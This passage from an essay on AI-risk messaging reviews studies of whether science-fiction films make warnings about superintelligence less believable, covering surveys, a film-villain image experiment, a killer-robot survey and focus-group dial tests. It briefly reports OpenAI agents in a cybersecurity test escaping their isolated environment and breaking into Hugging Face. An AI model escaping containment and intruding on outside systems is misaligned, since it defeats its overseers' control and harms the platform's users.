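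People who named a film were no more favorable to AI than others, though they should have been if thinking of films made people complacent. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and politics, the difference was 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who mentioned a danger, such as surveillance or a takeover, were 0.26 points less supportive. These averages could hide opposite reactions.

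The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. How often someone watched science fiction did not by itself predict how their support for AI had changed, but it seemed to matter in combination with other habits. Watching a lot of it was associated with declining support among people who often talked about technology, and with growing support among people who followed technology news. But these combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in later opinions.

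The interviews in Budapest offer the best support for the idea that films weaken warnings. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Only six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought films exaggerate a real problem. But the students typically expected the worst scenarios to be 100 to 200 years away, if they happened at all. A person who thinks this way can agree with a warning about superintelligence and still see no reason to act on it now.

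Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. This is plausible, but the researchers did not give anyone a warning, so they could not observe it. They did find what they call a "boomerang effect", in which a few students had become more positive about AI because they thought films were too negative. This is the closest the research on films comes to showing a backfire effect. But the students were describing years of watching films or hearing about them, and they may be wrong about how they formed their opinions.

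Films may also be losing some of their influence. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. In the later ones, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI. That experience made the films seem more realistic to some and more exaggerated to others.

### Film villains beside a warning

One experiment put pictures of film villains next to a warning about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans as the results on people's associations with AI, so the two sets of results are not independent. Everyone read a definition of AI and was then randomly assigned to read one of two texts, both, or neither. The "social progress" text said that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" text said that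 AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

The researchers also randomly assigned which pictures participants saw. One group saw the Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, and another saw two friendly-looking personal robots. A third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the Marvel films. The fourth saw no picture. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

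The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but the texts made a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who had read about progress and 2.41 among those who had read about danger. People who had read neither text averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group. The two texts therefore had different effects, but the experiment cannot show whether the hopeful one raised support, the frightening one lowered it, or both.

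The combinations of pictures and text are more relevant to the fear that films make warnings laughable. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the text about danger. If a picture of the Terminator made people laugh off the idea that AI could end humanity, this group should have been among the more relaxed.

The warning seems to have lowered support mainly when film villains accompanied it. Readers of the text about danger averaged 2.41 overall, so those who read it with another picture or none must have averaged about 2.48, almost exactly the score of people who read no text. However, the villain group's 2.22 is the lowest of 16 averages, each based on roughly 120 people, so it is likely to be partly luck. An overall test did find that the effect of the text depended on the picture (p = 0.01).

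Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew too little about AI to interpret the pictures alone could interpret them alongside a text with a similar meaning. The researchers asked only about support for AI, so the result doesn't show that the villains made the warning more believable. A frightening picture may reduce people's support for AI without convincing them that it will end humanity.

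Research on autonomous weapons suggests the same. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the survey used the term "killer robots". They also gave participants a list of science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half the participants answered this before the questions about the weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards.

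Neither the name nor the reminder of films changed opinion overall. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a shift of several percentage points. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and this difference was larger when the questions about films came first. This suggests the reminder made devoted viewers more worried rather than more dismissive. But they were a small part of the sample and may have differed from other people in ways unrelated to films.

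Carpenter concluded in a blog post that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, not because of the name. The same may not be true of superintelligence. People can imagine an armed drone that picks its own targets without believing that AI will ever outthink humanity, so they may have less reason to dismiss the drone as fiction.

### Two rounds of dial tests

In Engagious's dial tests of messages on AI risk in the summer of 2026, participants thought of films and took the risk more seriously in the same session. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

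Engagious then rewrote the script around a recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants in the second round had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people no longer saw talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering.

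The new script also acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script may have prompted this by giving people a familiar reference point. The break-in alone might have reminded them of films, since a computer escaping its makers' control is a standard plot.

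A participant who says "Terminator" might mean that the person giving the warning has watched too many films, or that the film is coming true. Engagious describes "science fiction becoming science reality", which suggests the second meaning, but does not quote the participants who named the films.

The result does not show that speakers should bring up Hollywood themselves, because Engagious changed at least three things between the rounds:

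| Part of the script | Round one, July 28–29 | Round two, August 13 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to worry about catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Resemblance to films | No open acknowledgement | Open acknowledgement |
| Argument about harm to people | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanizing |

Dropping the executives could have helped even if nothing had replaced them. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults answered questions aloud, including one that quoted Musk's warning that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but most did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out that he was building AI while warning about it. Such distrust doesn't explain why the same argument worked better with liberals than with conservatives in the dial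 tests.

The argument about dehumanization also scored much better than the one it replaced, which had done poorly because AI users did not think AI was making them dumber. Participants who agreed with the speaker about present problems may have been more willing to listen to what followed. Acknowledging Hollywood may have weakened an objection by raising it first. It may equally have had no effect, or even done some harm that the story of the break-in outweighed.

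The break-in is still the most likely explanation. Engagious had not expected to need a real example, and reports that people who heard only conjecture in the first round later heard about a real event. But Engagious does not give the number of participants or their scores, so the meaning of "sizable" is unclear.

Films may not be the only reason people disbelieve warnings about AI. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, participants also disbelieved its miraculous claims about health, longevity, food and the economy, so they may distrust any enormous claim about AI that comes without an example. If so, a comparison with gorillas needs an example too, because it shows what a more capable species did to a weaker one but not that an AI has ever escaped anyone's control. A speaker could describe a real incident first and then mention the gorillas.

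A warning that sounds like fiction may also do a campaigner less harm than it seems to. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still want a kill switch for today's AI.

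An experiment could separate the effect of the incident from that of the acknowledgement by assigning each at random. Everyone would read the same basic warning. Half would also read a description of the break-in and, independently, half would read an acknowledgement that the warning sounds like Hollywood. About 3,100 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who are worried, from either addition, because every participant counts toward both comparisons. Detecting a 5-point difference in how well the acknowledgement works with and without the incident would require about four times as many.

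The same experiment could test whether animal comparisons remind people of films. The researcher would add the gorilla comparison to the warning for a random half of the participants, then ask everyone what the warning had reminded them of. If people who read the comparison named films no more often than the rest, speakers would have less reason to worry that it makes their warnings sound like science fiction.

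### Whether films make people expect the worst

Films might even help a speaker who uses an animal comparison. Almost three times as many of YouGov's British respondents expected a superintelligence to treat people poorly as expected it to treat them well. YouGov did not ask why, but films are an obvious possible reason. One of the students in Budapest estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control of us.

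If this expectation comes from films, they should make a benign reading less likely. A listener who accepts that AI will be in charge still has to imagine what that would be like, and someone brought up on *Terminator* may imagine a war or a dictatorship before a well-run reserve. The resemblance to a film could then make the warning both less believable and more frightening. Suppose a listener's estimate of the chance that AI takes control falls by a quarter as a result. If their estimate of the chance that AI in control would treat people badly rises by more than a third, they will still see a greater overall risk of bad treatment.

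The evidence that films have such an effect is mixed. Scientific American cites a University of Texas at Austin survey as showing that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI. But people who already fear AI may also find films about it more convincing, and a single survey cannot easily show which came first. The 2020 experiment involving film villains and the autonomous weapons study's findings on devoted viewers both suggest that films can add to fear. However, Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to mention a danger when they thought of AI.

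The interviews suggest how both findings could be true. Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and separately asked what they thought would happen. Many could easily describe a robot uprising but thought it unlikely. People may therefore get images of AI from films without believing them. The images could matter later if an event such as the break-in at Hugging Face makes believing them seem reasonable.

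Images from films also suggest ideas a speaker may not want. Javorsky says that people who imagine a powerful AI tend to give it a "Machiavellian soul", although real AI systems have no malevolence. A listener who thinks only a hateful machine would harm people can easily reply, as one objector in the Rethink Priorities study did, that AI is unlikely to have a reason to take over because it has no emotions.

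The gorilla comparison is a better answer to this objection than a film is, because humans harmed gorillas without hating them. It also corrects the impression that people could win a fight against AI. One student imagined a civil war between humans and robots, but gorillas have never been able to fight a war against humans.

The comparison with pets has the opposite problem. Students in Budapest struggled to describe a good future with AI, and only a few mentioned any fiction that had helped them, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*. Those who could describe a good future mostly talked about an easy life, with robots that would cook, clean and wash the dishes. Pets have a similarly easy life, so warning these students that they will end up as pets may give them a pleasant picture of the future that they hadn't found in films.
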